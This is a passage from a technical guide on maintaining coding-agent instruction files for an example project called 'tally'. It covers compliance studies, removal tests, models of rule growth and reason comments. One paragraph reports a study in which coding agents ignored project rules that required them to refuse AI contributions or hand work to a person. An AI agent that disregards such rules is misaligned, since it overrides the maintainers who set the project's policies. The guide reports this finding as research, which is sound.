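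Part of this split comes from small samples. Half of the instructions had three relevant commits or fewer, and 26.3% had only one, so their rate could only be 0% or 100%. The split remains among instructions with at least five relevant commits, but a faulty script that gives the same wrong answer every time could also produce it. One of the researchers read 94 of the scripts and found that only 71.3% checked what the instruction required. A common fault was to treat an example in the file, such as a particular filename, as the requirement. Such a script fails commits that obeyed the rule, so the 37.3% is probably too high. Other scripts reported compliance without evidence, which would lower the figure.

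Even perfectly accurate compliance figures wouldn't show what the rules achieved, because they include no comparison with agents that hadn't received the rules. A rule that agents always follow may be essential, or it may describe what they would do anyway. A maintainer can still use compliance to decide which rules to look at first. Rules that agents always follow are candidates for a removal test. If agents never follow a rule, the maintainer should check whether it reaches them at all, then reword it, enforce it with a hook or delete it.

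Some rules seem especially unlikely to work as written instructions. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (2026) covers projects that restrict AI contributions. It found that four agents, unaided, never complied with rules that required them to refuse a task or hand it to a person. The agents rarely opened the policy file, but even quoting the ban to them raised compliance for only one agent, to 10% at most.

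### Following many rules at once

In 2023, researchers studying instruction following introduced tests in which a program can check whether a model followed its instructions, and later studies used the same method. The models from that period are obsolete, so the relevant figures are from 2025 and 2026.

In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models between one and twelve requirements for a single answer. As the number of requirements grew, the chance of meeting any one of them fell slowly, but the chance of meeting them all fell quickly. When given eight requirements, one model met about 41% of them but met all eight only 5.7% of the time. With seven requirements, even the strongest model met them all less than half the time.

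Much of this is simple arithmetic. If an agent follows each rule 98% of the time, and its lapses are independent, it follows all 30 applicable rules in 0.98³⁰, or about 55%, of tasks, even if the model itself gets no worse. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) reports the same pattern for code, where models kept their programming ability but were less able to satisfy several style rules together.

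Models may also follow individual rules less reliably once the number of rules passes a certain point. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) summarises an experiment with 10 to 500 rules, each requiring the model to include a keyword. As the number of rules grew, the strongest models' compliance was stable at first and then declined more sharply.

McMillan's results for instruction files are more reassuring. Across 1,650 Claude Code sessions, neither the file's length, from 25 to 500 lines, nor the rule's position had a detectable effect on whether agents added the `// @tracked` comment. Older research had found that models use information in the middle of a long text less well. Zhang and colleagues also found no drop in success with up to 50 rules.

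These findings are compatible if compliance depends on how many rules apply to the same piece of work. Most of the text in McMillan's long files was irrelevant to the first line of a function, whereas all of Vasileva's requirements applied to the same answer. McMillan also tested only one very easy rule, so those results don't show that Anthropic's advice to stay under 200 lines is wrong. A maintainer who wants better compliance should probably start where many rules apply to one kind of task, and worry less about total length.

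Compliance depended more on the work itself. It differed by 26.2 points between two of McMillan's tasks, and each additional function the agent wrote in a session was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of the comment, although the decline wasn't steady.

### Testing one rule by removing it

A team can test directly whether `tally` needs a particular rule, which published averages can't show. Suppose Ana and Ben have merged lines 3 and 7 into "Add a test with every change, but do not change or delete existing tests," and now wonder whether agents still need the first half.

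1. **Choose tasks that the rule governs.** Past changes to `tally` work well, because the team can restore the code to just before each one. Records of agents' mistakes are another source. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi logged 118 failures, nearly all of them within six weeks.
2. **Decide what to measure before running anything.** Here a script can check whether the agent's change adds a test. Whether the existing tests pass would be the wrong measure.
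3. **Prepare two copies of the project that differ only in the rule.** The model and the harness version should be the same for both. No other file that the agent loads should repeat the rule, including a developer's personal file.
4. **Run every task several times in each copy,** with a new session each time.
5. **Compare the two shares,** and read some of the changes for side effects that the script can't detect.

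Tests of a rule need repeating because an agent's results vary a lot between runs. Zhang and colleagues took 17 tasks that Claude Code had solved reliably and ran them again with no rules, and it failed about 12% of them. A single failure after deleting a rule is therefore almost no evidence that the rule was needed.

### How many runs a test needs

The number of runs depends on the size of the effect. If p is the share of runs with the desired result when the rule is present, and q the share when it is absent, the usual approximation is:

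```
runs per version = 7.85 × [p(1 − p) + q(1 − q)] / (p − q)²
```

This many runs give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the conventional 5% significance level. Suppose agents add a test in 90% of runs with the rule and 80% without it. Each version then needs 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.16) / 0.01, or about 197 runs. The last column below uses $1.30 a run, the average cost for Claude Code with a developer's instruction file in Gloaguen and colleagues' experiment.

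| With the rule | Without it | Runs per version | Cost of both versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 29 | $75 |
| 90% | 80% | 197 | $510 |
| 90% | 85% | 683 | $1,780 |
| 90% | 88% | 3,839 | $9,980 |

For an all-or-nothing rule like McMillan's comment, five runs with the rule and five without can be enough. If all five runs with the rule comply and none of the others do, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.008).

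The formula treats every run as independent, but repeated runs of one task tend to have similar outcomes. The team therefore learns more from running new tasks than from repeating old ones. Khatri estimates that detecting a 10-point effect takes 120 to 200 different tasks, more than a small project is likely to have.

Most teams therefore can't detect small effects, and deleting a short rule saves too little money to cover a $500 test. A test of 30 runs per version can still show whether the rule makes a large difference. If the rule doesn't, the team can decide on other grounds, such as whether it interferes with other rules.

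A removal test is a poor guide to rules against rare but serious mistakes. If agents never cache exchange rates in 30 runs without line 6, they could still do it nearly 10% of the time. That's far too often if caching could breach a contract, and the team would do better to find out why the rule exists.

### Why two useful rules can each look useless

Suppose `tally`'s file also says "A change isn't finished until a test covers it." The team removes one rule at a time and gets these hypothetical results.

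| "Add a test with every change" | "A change isn't finished until a test covers it" | Runs that add a test |
|---|---|---|
| Present | Present | 95% |
| Removed | Present | 94% |
| Present | Removed | 95% |
| Removed | Removed | 60% |

Each rule looks useless because the other has the same effect. A team that deleted both because of the second and third rows would lose 35 points. It should delete one, then retest the other before changing it.

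The removal experiment by Zhang and colleagues can understate a rule's effect when other rules overlap with it. Their 18 rules included "Make minimal, targeted changes", "Do not refactor unrelated code" and "Do not modify files unrelated to the issue", which overlap heavily. Removing the first changed the success rate by only 2.9 points, or one task, but the agent still had the other two.

One rule can also offset the harm done by another. In one of five pairs that Zhang and colleagues tested, the first rule alone lowered the success rate by 17 points, and adding the second brought it back to what it was with no rules. It's therefore safer to group rules by subject, remove a whole group, and restore rules one at a time if the results get worse.

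A rule may also duplicate text outside the instruction file. *Beyond the Prompt* reports that 28.7% of all lines in Cursor rules were duplicates, which suggests that developers often copy from documentation or shared templates that the agent may already be able to read. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend leaving out anything the README already covers. This shortens the file, but the agent only gets the information if it opens the README, so it's worth testing the agent with the rule removed and the README in place.

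### Rules that newer models no longer need

Some rules stop being useful when the model improves. The software engineer Addy Osmani describes this in his own files in *Audit your Agent files* (2026). He admits he went past Anthropic's 200-line target by including long examples, repeating text from READMEs, and adding a rule whenever the agent made a mistake. He now runs Claude Code's `/doctor` command every few weeks and asks whether each instruction is still worth keeping.

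Osmani also reports official advice to delete the whole configuration every couple of months and rebuild only what matters. He says people are afraid to do this because quality might drop and they have no quick way to compare or restore their setup. Git makes it easy to restore a file, but a drop in quality is hard to notice, judging by the run counts above. Deleting everything also removes the rules against rare mistakes, and the effect may not show for months. Reviewing suspect rules in groups is slower but safer.

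The advice that `/doctor prompt-audit` flags as outdated is reasonable to test, but a model's assessment that a rule is no longer needed isn't evidence of how the model behaves without it.

Zhang and colleagues expect rules about how to code to lose their value first, as training improves models' style and process. Rules that express an organisation's priorities should last longer, because training can't supply those priorities. This is plausible, but they tested one model at one time, so their data can't show whether rules lose value as models change. A team can check whether a rule is still needed by running the same tasks without it on the old model and the new one. If the old model adds tests in 60% of runs and the new one does in 95%, a rule requiring tests is no longer worth keeping.

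`tally`'s line 8 is the kind of rule most likely to have expired. Removing a nearly identical rule, "Write clear, readable code", from the 18 curated rules made little difference to the success rate. Passing tests don't measure readability, so that result isn't conclusive, but the line is too vague for anyone to check, and the maintainers risk little by deleting it. Line 6 is less likely to expire, because even a better model would need to be told what the exchange-rate supplier's contract allows.

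## Deleting rules when nobody remembers why they were added

Nobody on `tally` can say why line 6 forbids caching exchange rates, and a removal test can't show whether the rule is still needed. A maintainer will probably keep the line, since it does almost no harm today and deleting it might breach a contract.

Chakrabarti (2026), in *Why Does CLAUDE.md Keep Growing?*, argues that instruction files grow because people forget why they added a rule and then don't dare delete it. Chakrabarti calls this "catastrophic remembering", after catastrophic forgetting, in which a neural network loses old skills while learning new ones. The paper combines edit histories from GitHub with experiments in which language models maintain a prompt. The histories are good evidence that people seldom delete an individual rule once it has survived a few edits, but weaker evidence that forgetting is the cause.

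### How the number of rules grows

Chakrabarti rebuilt every version of the instruction files in 1,867 repositories, using the repository list from Chatlatanagulchai and colleagues. A program split each version into rules (single clauses that tell the agent to do something), leaving out headings, tables and code. It then matched the rules in each version with those in the next, counting a lightly reworded rule as the same rule. On 50 hand-labelled transitions, the program made no false matches and found 93% of the true ones.

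This produced 247,694 rule lifetimes. Over a file's history, the number of rules more than tripled on average, rising by 226%. Outside wholesale rewrites, a commit added 4.7 more rules than it removed. The average length of a rule never rose by more than 10%, so files grow almost entirely because people add rules rather than expand old ones. The median file ended with 39 rules.

Most files grow modestly, but a minority grow many times over and raise the average. In one of Chakrabarti's checks, median growth was only about 19% among files with more than one version. `tally`'s AGENTS.md doubled from four lines to eight, which puts its growth between the median and the average.

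### Wholesale rewrites

About half of the rules, 125,270, disappeared before the end of their file's history. Most of them disappeared in a rewrite, which Chakrabarti defines as a commit that removes at least 75% of the rules in a file with five or more.

| How the rule disappeared | Rules | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In a rewrite | 84,233 | 67.2% |
| Moved to another instruction file | 682 | 0.5% |
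| Deleted in an ordinary edit | 40,355 | 32.2% |

A person who throws out a whole file doesn't need a reason for each rule in it. With a looser cut-off of 50%, the histories contain 1,353 rewrites. The median rewrite removed 46 rules and added 14, and about a quarter left the file with no rules.

Chakrabarti followed 52 files for ten commits before and after their first rewrite. The median file grew by 2.8% per commit before the rewrite, lost 73.1% of its rules in it, and then grew by 4.8% per commit. The later growth is faster only as a percentage, since a file with 100 rules would gain about 2.8 per commit before the rewrite, then drop to 27 rules and gain about 1.3 per commit. Growth can be faster immediately after a rewrite. In a larger group of 317 files, again with the 50% cut-off, the median file went from 49% below its old size to 33% below within two commits.

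Ten commits after the rewrite, the median file in the smaller group was still 60.7% below its old size. An earlier version of the paper reported that files regain 91.5% of their size within ten commits. Vaughan (2026) repeats that figure in *Catastrophic Remembering* and calls rewrites counterproductive because of it. The current figures don't support this, since a file growing at 4.8% per commit would take about 28 commits to return to its old size.

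A rewrite helps for a while, but it can remove a useful rule like line 6 along with the useless ones. Files that record the reasoning behind some of their rules had 33% fewer rewrites. This is only a correlation, and it may arise because careful maintainers both write reasons down and prune regularly. Chakrabarti found such a record for only 0.9% of rules. That category is much narrower than directives that give any reason, which made up about a quarter of the directives in Zarzycki's census.

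### A model of forgetting

Chakrabarti turns the argument about forgetting into a model with a few steps.

1. A maintainer deletes a rule only after establishing that it is excess. Without knowing why the rule exists, they would have to test it, and because overlapping rules can hide each other's effects, a complete test would try every combination. A file with 39 rules has about 550 billion.
2. Knowing the reason makes this a single check. The chance that someone deletes a rule at the next commit is therefore the chance that the reason is still recoverable, multiplied by the chance that the rule is excess.
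3. People lose reasons at a steady rate, so the chance of recovering one shrinks by the same percentage with every commit.

In symbols, with the chance of being excess held constant at s for simplicity, b as the rate of forgetting and A as the number of rules added per commit:

```
Chance of deletion at age a:    h(a) = s × e^(−b × a)
Share surviving to age a:       S(a) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × ... × (1 − h(a))
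Expected size after t commits:  A × (S(0) + S(1) + ... + S(t − 1))
```

Age is the number of commits to the instruction file since someone added the rule. Chakrabarti prefers this to calendar time because nobody reviews the rules in a file that nobody edits. The fitted values are s = 0.072 and b = 0.222, so a rule's chance of deletion halves about every 3.1 commits.

| Age in commits | Chance of deletion at that commit | Share of rules still in the file |
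|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.8% | 94.2% |
| 4 | 3.0% | 84.0% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 76.9% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 74.7% |
| No limit | Approaches zero | 74.5% |

The last column stops falling because the chances in the middle column shrink so fast that they add up to only about 0.29, however long a rule lasts. By this estimate, 74.5% of rules would stay forever unless someone rewrote the file.

Suppose a team adds six rules per commit. On average, it keeps 4.47 of them for good and eventually deletes the other 1.53. Once the file has been around for a while, each commit therefore adds six rules and removes about one and a half, so the file grows linearly. It would have about 454 rules after 100 commits and 901 after 200.

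A project may still need a rule that nobody ever deletes. The fitted s is probably low partly because people don't reconsider every rule each time they open the file. Taken literally, it would mean that only 7.2% of rules are excess, and pruning would hardly be worthwhile. The model doesn't separate rules that people keep because they're needed from rules that people haven't reconsidered, so a maintainer can't use the 74.5% to estimate how much of a file could be deleted.

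### A minimum chance of deletion

The file keeps growing forever only if the chance of deleting a rule falls all the way to zero. If the chance stopped falling at any level above zero, every rule would eventually be deleted, and the file's size would level off. The next table continues the example of six additions per commit. In its last column, the chance follows the same curve down to 1% and then stays there.

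| Commits | Rules if the chance approaches zero | Rules if it never drops below 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 231 | 203 |
| 100 | 454 | 325 |
| 200 | 901 | 443 |
| 400 | 1,795 | 502 |
| No limit | Grows forever | 511 |

At 511 rules, a small chance of deletion per rule adds up to six deletions per commit, offsetting the six additions. To keep that chance constant, a team has to reconsider more old rules as the file grows. If it deletes a fixed number of rules per commit but adds more than that, the file keeps growing.

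The histories are too short to rule out a low minimum chance of deletion. Chakrabarti plots the fitted curve over four half-lives, or about 12 commits, and the chance is still about 0.45% at that age. If it later leveled off at 0.3%, the curve up to that age would look much the same, but the file would eventually stop growing.

The 74.5% also depends on how steeply the chance of deletion falls. The fitted curve drops by about 20% per commit, but a separate estimate in the same paper puts the drop at only about 4%. If the chance started at the same level and fell that slowly, about 19% of rules would never be deleted. The file would still grow without limit, but in the example it would gain about one rule per commit instead of four or five.

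Rewrites also keep a rule's chance of removal above zero. If a team rewrites its file every 50 commits and removes 73.1% of the rules each time, the average chance of removal is about 1.5% per commit. Real files can therefore grow and shrink for years with no overall growth, and the model's linear growth describes only the periods between rewrites.

### Other reasons why old rules survive

Forgetting isn't the only process that could affect how often people delete old rules. Chakrabarti compares it with four others.

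| Explanation | Expected pattern | What the histories contain |
|---|---|---|
| Staleness: the project changes and old rules stop applying | Older rules are more likely to go | They are less likely to go |
| Drift: the file moves on to new subjects | Older rules are more likely to go | They are less likely to go |
| Fragile rules: bad rules go early and sound ones remain | The chance falls in the pattern that a standard model of such differences predicts | That model fits worse than a constant chance |
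| Diluted effort: people do the same amount of tidying in an ever larger file | Total deletions stay level as the file grows | Deletions increase, but less than the file does |

The result on staleness shows that most deletions have other causes, but rules may still go stale at a high rate. People often don't notice stale lines, and an unnoticed line doesn't become more likely to be deleted as it ages.

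Rules become less likely to be deleted as they age. This seems to be partly because some rules are more likely to survive than others, and partly because the effort of deleting rules is spread over more of them as files grow. Among rules with the same text in at least two repositories, differences between the texts accounted for 30.8% of the decline. When a file doubles in size, deletions increase by only about 67%, so each rule is about a sixth less likely to be deleted. The chance of deletion still fell with age after Chakrabarti controlled for file size.

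Two findings more directly support the idea that people keep rules because they have forgotten why they were added. People delete their own rules 1.33 times as often as other people's, and the chance of deletion falls more steeply in files that several people have edited. But people may also hesitate to delete a colleague's rule when they know why it exists. Chakrabarti acknowledges that the number of editors doesn't show whether the rule's author has left.

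None of these tests rules out another explanation, that developers give new rules a trial period. A developer might add a rule, watch the agent for a session or two, and delete the rule if it doesn't help. If the rule is still there after a few commits, the trial is over and the rule stays. This explanation fits a half-life of 3.1 commits at least as well as forgetting does. Edits to busy files are often only about a day apart, so if forgetting were the explanation, half the reasons for the rules in those files would have to become unrecoverable within a few days. The study included no interviews or surveys, so it didn't directly measure what maintainers remembered.

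The estimates cover only ordinary deletions and exclude rewrites, which account for two-thirds of all disappearances. Chakrabarti assumes that people don't judge rules individually during a rewrite, but someone who keeps a quarter of a file has still decided which rules to keep. If teams clear out old rules mainly in large clean-ups, excluding those clean-ups makes old rules look less likely to be deleted than they are. The decline doesn't seem to depend on the exact cut-off for a rewrite. Vaughan reports a similar decline, about 3% per commit, from the earlier version, which counted any commit that removed half the rules as a rewrite. Both versions, however, describe only small edits.

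### Growth in programs and organisations

The engineer Meir Lehman described similar growth in software in 1980. By Lehman's laws, a program in regular use has to keep changing to suit its surroundings, and it becomes more complex unless people work to simplify it. This growth comes from outside demands, such as users wanting new features. Such demands must add some rules to instruction files too, since `tally` needed no rule on exchange rates until it handled several currencies. Chakrabarti's claim is stronger, because under the forgetting model a file would grow even if the project did not change. It is unknown how much of the 226% comes from projects that needed more rules.

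Organisations also accumulate written rules. March, Schulz and Zhou (2000), in *The Dynamics of Rules*, used Stanford University records to study how people create, revise and eliminate such rules. Chakrabarti borrows from this line of research the idea of relating a rule's chance of change to its age, and excludes rewrites partly because of the book.

Growth could also slow because people add fewer rules. Schulz found in 1998 that an organisation creates new rules less often as it accumulates more of them. If instruction files behave the same way, a file could approach a stable size with few deletions. The forgetting model assumes a constant rate of additions, so a long-lived file could grow more slowly than the straight line.

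### Testing reason comments

If forgetting why rules were added makes instruction files grow, writing down the reasons should stop the growth. Chakrabarti tested this by using comments to record the reasons, in a setting where the right number of rules is known. The tests used IFEval, a 2023 benchmark of writing tasks with instructions that a program can check, such as using a certain word exactly five times. Chakrabarti hid the instructions and made a model rediscover them.

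1. The answering model, Claude Haiku 4.5, receives a vague task such as "draft a product announcement", together with the current prompt.
2. A program checks the answer against some of the hidden instructions and returns an unspecific complaint, for instance that the word count is off.
3. Another copy of Haiku 4.5, the maintainer, adds or deletes rules in the prompt. It has no memory of earlier rounds.
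4. In some runs, the maintainer attaches a comment to each new rule. Later maintainers see the comment, but the answering model doesn't.

Excess size is the number of rules in the prompt divided by the number of hidden instructions, minus one. There were 2.2 hidden instructions on average.

| Comments | Rounds | Excess size | Hidden instructions satisfied |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | +60.4% | 39.0% |
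| Text shaped like comments, with no useful content | 15 | +53.2% | 40.3% |
| Reasons | 15 | −5.8% | 38.2% |
| None | 51 | +211.3% | 44.0% |
| Reasons | 51 | +1.4% | 44.0% |

After 51 rounds, the prompts without comments averaged nearly seven rules, and those with reasons averaged about two. The hidden task never changed, so new requirements can't explain this growth.

The small prompts still performed poorly. The answering model satisfied 85.6% of the requirements with the original instructions and 22.2% with an empty prompt. Both groups reached 44.0%, only about a third of the way from the empty prompt to the original instructions. An excess size near zero therefore means that the prompts had about the right number of rules, even though many were wrong or missing.

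The average also combines prompts that were too long with prompts that were too short. In the 15-round test, maintainers with reason comments emptied 12.1% of the prompts, compared with 2.4% without comments. About 37% of the commented prompts were within a quarter of the right size, slightly more than the 33% without comments.

#### Comments from the wrong task

A further test of 64 tasks, each run three times, compared four versions of the handover between maintainers. Chakrabarti first removed original instructions that had turned out to be unnecessary, then measured excess size against this slightly smaller minimum.

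| Handover | Rules at the end | Excess size |
|---|---|---|
| No comments | 2.9 | +56.0% |
| Comments written but never shown to later maintainers | 2.4 | +35.9% |
| Comments from a different task | 1.8 | −0.2% |
| The task's own comments | 2.0 | +12.7% |

Comments from the wrong task produced prompts at least as small as real comments did, possibly because a comment that plainly doesn't fit makes the rule look like a mistake, so the maintainer deletes it. Chakrabarti's claim that real reasons give the smallest prompts applies only where satisfaction is equal. Satisfaction in the four groups ranged from 37.8% to 43.0%, and the margin of error for a single group was more than four points, so any difference in quality is hard to establish. Comments clearly changed how many rules the models kept, but this test gives little evidence that true reasons helped them choose the right ones.

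#### Conditions that affected the result

In other tests, the content of the comments mattered. When comments described earlier attempts but not their outcomes, excess size reached 70.0%, worse than with no comments. Leaving out how often a failure had recurred removed 37% of the benefit.

Comments helped only because the feedback was poor. Chakrabarti had to search for conditions under which the groups differed at all, and found five that had to hold together, including vague complaints and at least ten rounds. When the maintainer could see the full specification of the checks, excess size was only 3.0% without comments. A coding rule may therefore need a comment less if a test reports exactly what went wrong than if no test covers it.

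Stronger models added more rules when maintaining the prompt. Without comments, Opus 5's prompt ended with 6.7 times as many rules as necessary, compared with about 3.1 times for Sonnet 5 and 1.7 times for Haiku 4.5. Comments reduced this to about 3.2 times for Opus 5, which was still far too many, and about 1.2 times for Sonnet 5. These results come from one run of 64 tasks for each model, and the answering model was always Haiku 4.5.

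### Longer prompts and real repositories

Prompts with two or three rules don't represent a 39-rule file well, so Chakrabarti built longer ones from WildIFEval, a collection of real requests, each with several requirements written by people. Adding 16 irrelevant rules from other requests cut compliance with the relevant rules from 65.6% to 41.5%. After three rounds of maintenance, the answering model satisfied 62.0% of the requirements when the maintainer had comments and 50.4% without them. When another model graded the same answers, the gain from comments was 7.8 points instead of 11.6.

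The comments on the irrelevant rules stated that those rules had failed, so the maintainer didn't have to work out which rules were useless. The experiment shows that deleting rules known to be useless can help, but it doesn't show that a maintainer could identify them from ordinary reasons for adding them. When the prompt had no irrelevant rules, comments made no consistent difference.

The last test used instruction files from real repositories, on a small scale.

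| Version of the file | Requirements satisfied |
|---|---|
| Before the maintainers' rewrite | 42.1% |
| After the maintainers' rewrite | 37.5% |
| Pruned with reason comments | 44.2% |

The 17.7% improvement Chakrabarti reports is a comparison of the last two rows. Pruning with comments gained 2.1 points, or about 5%, over the file before the rewrite. Much of the reported gain therefore reflects how much worse the maintainers' rewrites had made the files. The 17.7% figure is relevant to someone about to rewrite a whole file, but the likely gain from pruning a file instead of leaving it alone is much smaller, and a small test can't establish whether it is real.

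### A reason comment for line 6

The comments in these experiments came from a maintainer that had just seen the failure. Nobody can do that for a rule from April, so the maintainers of `tally` first have to recover what they can from the April commit and the supplier's contract. Until they have an answer, an honest comment records how far the search has got:

```
<!-- Chen, 22 April 2026, with a change to tally/rates.py.
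Reason unknown. Chen doesn't remember it.
Possible reasons: a bug with old rates, or the supplier's terms.
5 December 2026: found no bug report. Nobody has read the contract yet.
Delete only if the contract allows us to store rates AND a test
catches totals based on outdated rates. -->

Never cache exchange rates between runs.
```

The comment lists two conditions because either reason could be the real one. It also saves the next maintainer from having to ask Chen again. Once the team has an answer, it can replace the comment with a shorter one that gives the failure, the outcome and the condition for deletion.

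| | If the contract was the reason | If a bug was the reason |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong | The supplier forbids customers to store rates | An agent cached rates, and two reports used last week's |
| What has happened since | A search of the code in December found no stored rates | No repeat since April |
| When to delete the rule | The project changes supplier, or the terms change | A test fails whenever rates are out of date |

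Guessing a rule's missing reason would be a mistake. "Caching caused wrong totals" sounds convincing, and a later maintainer who trusted it could fix the bug, delete the rule and breach the contract. A language model asked to supply missing reasons is likely to produce guesses like this. Soldani recommends asking Claude to propose a diff with a reason for every addition and removal. This is safer if each reason has to cite a commit, a failed test or a person.

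Chakrabarti advises keeping a person involved in every deletion and excluding safety-relevant rules from automated pruning until someone has tested it on such rules. Line 6 deserves the same caution because of the possible legal consequences.

Deleting a rule also deletes its comment, so the commit message should include the reason for the rule and what would justify bringing it back. Someone who later thinks of adding the same rule can then find the explanation by searching the history for the rule's wording.

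### Whether the agent sees the comments

According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code removes block-level HTML comments from CLAUDE.md files when it loads them, so the agent doesn't see reasons recorded that way. To be removed, a comment should stand on its own lines, as in the example above. Comments inside a code block stay in. Claude also sees the comments if it opens the file with its reading tool, which is useful when it is about to edit the rules. Anthropic documents this behavior only for CLAUDE.md, so a team that keeps its rules in AGENTS.md should check what happens there.

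For Codex, it is safer to assume that the agent sees the comments. Vaughan states that Codex strips them and cites OpenAI's guide to AGENTS.md, but the guide describes only how Codex joins the files and limits their total size. Older Codex code, preserved in *read all AGENTS.md up to git root*, joins the text of the files with blank lines and shows no step that removes comments. A team can test its own version by adding a comment and running a variation on a command from OpenAI's guide:

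```
codex --ask-for-approval never "Quote any HTML comments in your current instructions. Do not open any files."
```

If Codex quotes the comment, it received it. If it finds none, that is weaker evidence, because the model may have overlooked the comment.

Comments that the agent can see probably do little harm to its work. When Chakrabarti let the answering model read the comments, satisfaction changed by a statistically insignificant 1.7 points. The maintainers deleted fewer rules in that run, for reasons the paper doesn't explain, and the prompts ended 28.5% over the reference size instead of almost matching it.

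Size is the more practical problem with Codex, because of its default limit of 32 KiB. The comment on line 6 is about 350 characters long, and comments of that length on 39 rules would take up over 40% of the limit. The anywhere-agents project shares one instruction file between repositories. According to its *AGENTS.md Reference*, the file had grown to 74.6 KB in one repository, and most of it was explanation that no session acted on. Code reviews with the default limit lost the sections on writing and Git safety. The maintainers rewrote the file and moved the reasons to a separate page.

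A separate page keeps explanations out of the file the agent reads, but people have to remember to open it before they delete a rule. The `tally` file has only eight lines, so it can keep the comment beside the rule. A project with a hundred rules and developers who use Codex could shorten each comment to a date and a commit identifier, and put the full reason in the commit message.

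## Setting up owners, triggers and automatic checks

Three careful people worked on `tally`'s AGENTS.md, but none of them was responsible for the whole file, and nothing prompted them to reread it when the code changed. A maintenance procedure therefore has to assign an owner and define what triggers a review. The procedure below combines repairs from earlier sections with recommendations from researchers, vendors and other projects. Only a few of its steps are based on experiments, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

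| Step | When | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Name two owners and require one to approve each edit | Once | Advice |
| Check the lines that a code change affects | In the same pull request | Advice, drawn from observed edit histories |
| Correct a wrong path or command instead of deleting it | As soon as someone finds it | Experiment on three real lines |
| Keep shared guidance in one file | Once | Observed practice |
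| Let a program enforce whatever it can check | When adding or reviewing a rule | Experiments, with limitations |
| Move rarely needed procedures into files that load on demand | When reviewing the file | Advice |
| Search for dead references with a script | On each pull request | Observed practice, with measured error rates |
| Have a model audit all the instruction files | Monthly and after a model upgrade | Experiment in one repository; the interval is advice |
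| Let agents propose edits and have a person approve them | Always | Observed practice |

### Owners and required review

On GitHub, a file called CODEOWNERS assigns people to parts of a repository. For `tally` it could contain these lines:

```
/AGENTS.md   @ana @ben
/CLAUDE.md   @ana @ben
/.claude/    @ana @ben
/.github/    @ana @ben
```

If the team also requires code-owner review on its main branch, GitHub won't merge a pull request that changes these files until Ana or Ben approves it. Authors can't approve their own pull requests, so each owner reviews the other's edits. The last line protects the automatic checks, and also CODEOWNERS itself if the team keeps it in that folder.

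Reshabh Sharma's *ContextCov* (2026) recommends treating AGENTS.md as strictly as the workflow files in `.github/workflows/`, which tell GitHub what to run automatically. An edit to either can change every later run, even though the program's code stays the same.

Shanto and colleagues suggest naming the responsible reviewers in the instruction file. Only 25.6% of the AGENTS.md files in their sample had a section on ownership or contacts. CODEOWNERS seems a better place for the names, because GitHub uses it to request reviews and agents rarely need them. But CODEOWNERS can't assign owners to individual lines, so if someone else has to approve changes to a particular rule, the comment explaining the reason for that rule should name that person.

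Reviewers also need to know what to look for. *Editing Agent Instructions*, from the open-source project verl-omni, requires contributors to answer two questions before they change an instruction file: would an agent do the wrong thing without this rule, and does the rule conflict with any existing line?

### Events that should prompt an edit

Shanto and colleagues propose a maintenance protocol with three triggers for a review: an agent's error, a change to the repository, and a periodic accuracy check. They based it on the edit histories they studied and present it as practical advice, but they haven't tested whether it keeps files more accurate.

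A script can detect a moved path. These commands look at the files that a pull request moves or deletes, and print any line in an instruction file that still names the old location:

```
git diff --name-status --diff-filter=DR origin/main...HEAD | cut -f2 |
while read -r old; do
  for path in "$old" "$(dirname "$old")"; do
    [ -e "$path" ] || git grep -nF -e "$path" -- '*AGENTS.md' '*CLAUDE.md' .claude
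  done
done | sort -u
```

On 12 May, this script would have printed line 2 of AGENTS.md while the person moving the tests was still working on the change. It compares the pull request with the main branch, so the build system has to download the project's history first.

Changing a command causes less trouble if the project defines it in only one place. If AGENTS.md and the automated build both use `make test`, a developer can change how the tests run by editing the Makefile, and the line in AGENTS.md stays correct. verl-omni applies the same idea to settings by giving agents the command that prints a value instead of the value itself.

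A path check would not have detected the switch from `print()` to `logging`. The easiest safeguard is probably a question in the pull-request template, such as "Does this change a command, path or convention that AGENTS.md mentions?" Hassanzadeh Aliabadi automated a similar reminder with a hook that runs after Claude Code edits a file and lists the documents that usually change with that file. The hook was added a day before the study ended, so there is no evidence on whether it helped.

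Some changes that make an instruction file outdated happen outside the repository. *Read this before deleting your AGENTS.md*, from the analytics company PostHog, gives an example. The company's file told agents to send every merge through a queue and never to run `gh pr merge`. The developers paused the queue a couple of days later but forgot to update the line, which misdirected agents for 21 hours. One pull request was stuck for 10 hours, and another engineer spent 45 minutes finding the cause. Whoever changes a setting like this has to remember to update the instruction file, because the repository contains no trace of the change.

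#### After an agent makes a mistake

When an agent's pull request fails, or someone corrects an agent for the second time, it is tempting to add a rule immediately. Shanto and colleagues advise first establishing whether the instructions contributed to the error. The maintainer can go through these questions in order:

1. Did the agent receive the file? In Claude Code, `/context all` lists the instruction files that loaded at launch.
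2. Did a wrong line mislead the agent? If so, correct that line.
3. Does a rule already cover the mistake? If so, look for a conflict, reword the rule or enforce it. A second rule on the same subject probably won't help.
4. Could a program catch the mistake? If so, add a check.
5. If none of these applies, add a rule with a reason comment.

In Hassanzadeh Aliabadi's log of 118 failures, 57 needed only a correction to the affected document or record. Another 38 led to a change in code or configuration, and 23 led to a new or edited written rule. The proportions may differ in a software project.

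The prompt that led to the mistake is worth saving. PostHog recommends collecting such prompts in a file called `failures.md` and rerunning them whenever someone edits AGENTS.md. Hassanzadeh Aliabadi replayed five old failures with and without their fixes, in 30 sessions that took ten minutes and cost about $3.55. The agent finished four of the tasks, and in three of them the failure didn't occur even without the fix. Only one of those three tested the removal of a written rule, and each version ran three times. But at this price a team can repeat the test after every model upgrade, so the reason comment should include the model version that made the mistake.

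Corrections can also end up in the wrong place. According to Anthropic, when a developer asks Claude to remember something, Claude Code saves it to its local notes, which colleagues' agents never receive. To share the correction, the developer has to ask Claude to add it to the project's instruction file.

### One source for several agents

Claude Code, Codex and Copilot can all read AGENTS.md, so a team can keep its shared guidance there. The team then has to decide what to do with CLAUDE.md.

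| Arrangement | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| No CLAUDE.md | Claude Code stops reading AGENTS.md for anyone who adds a private CLAUDE.local.md, and some sessions can't read it directly |
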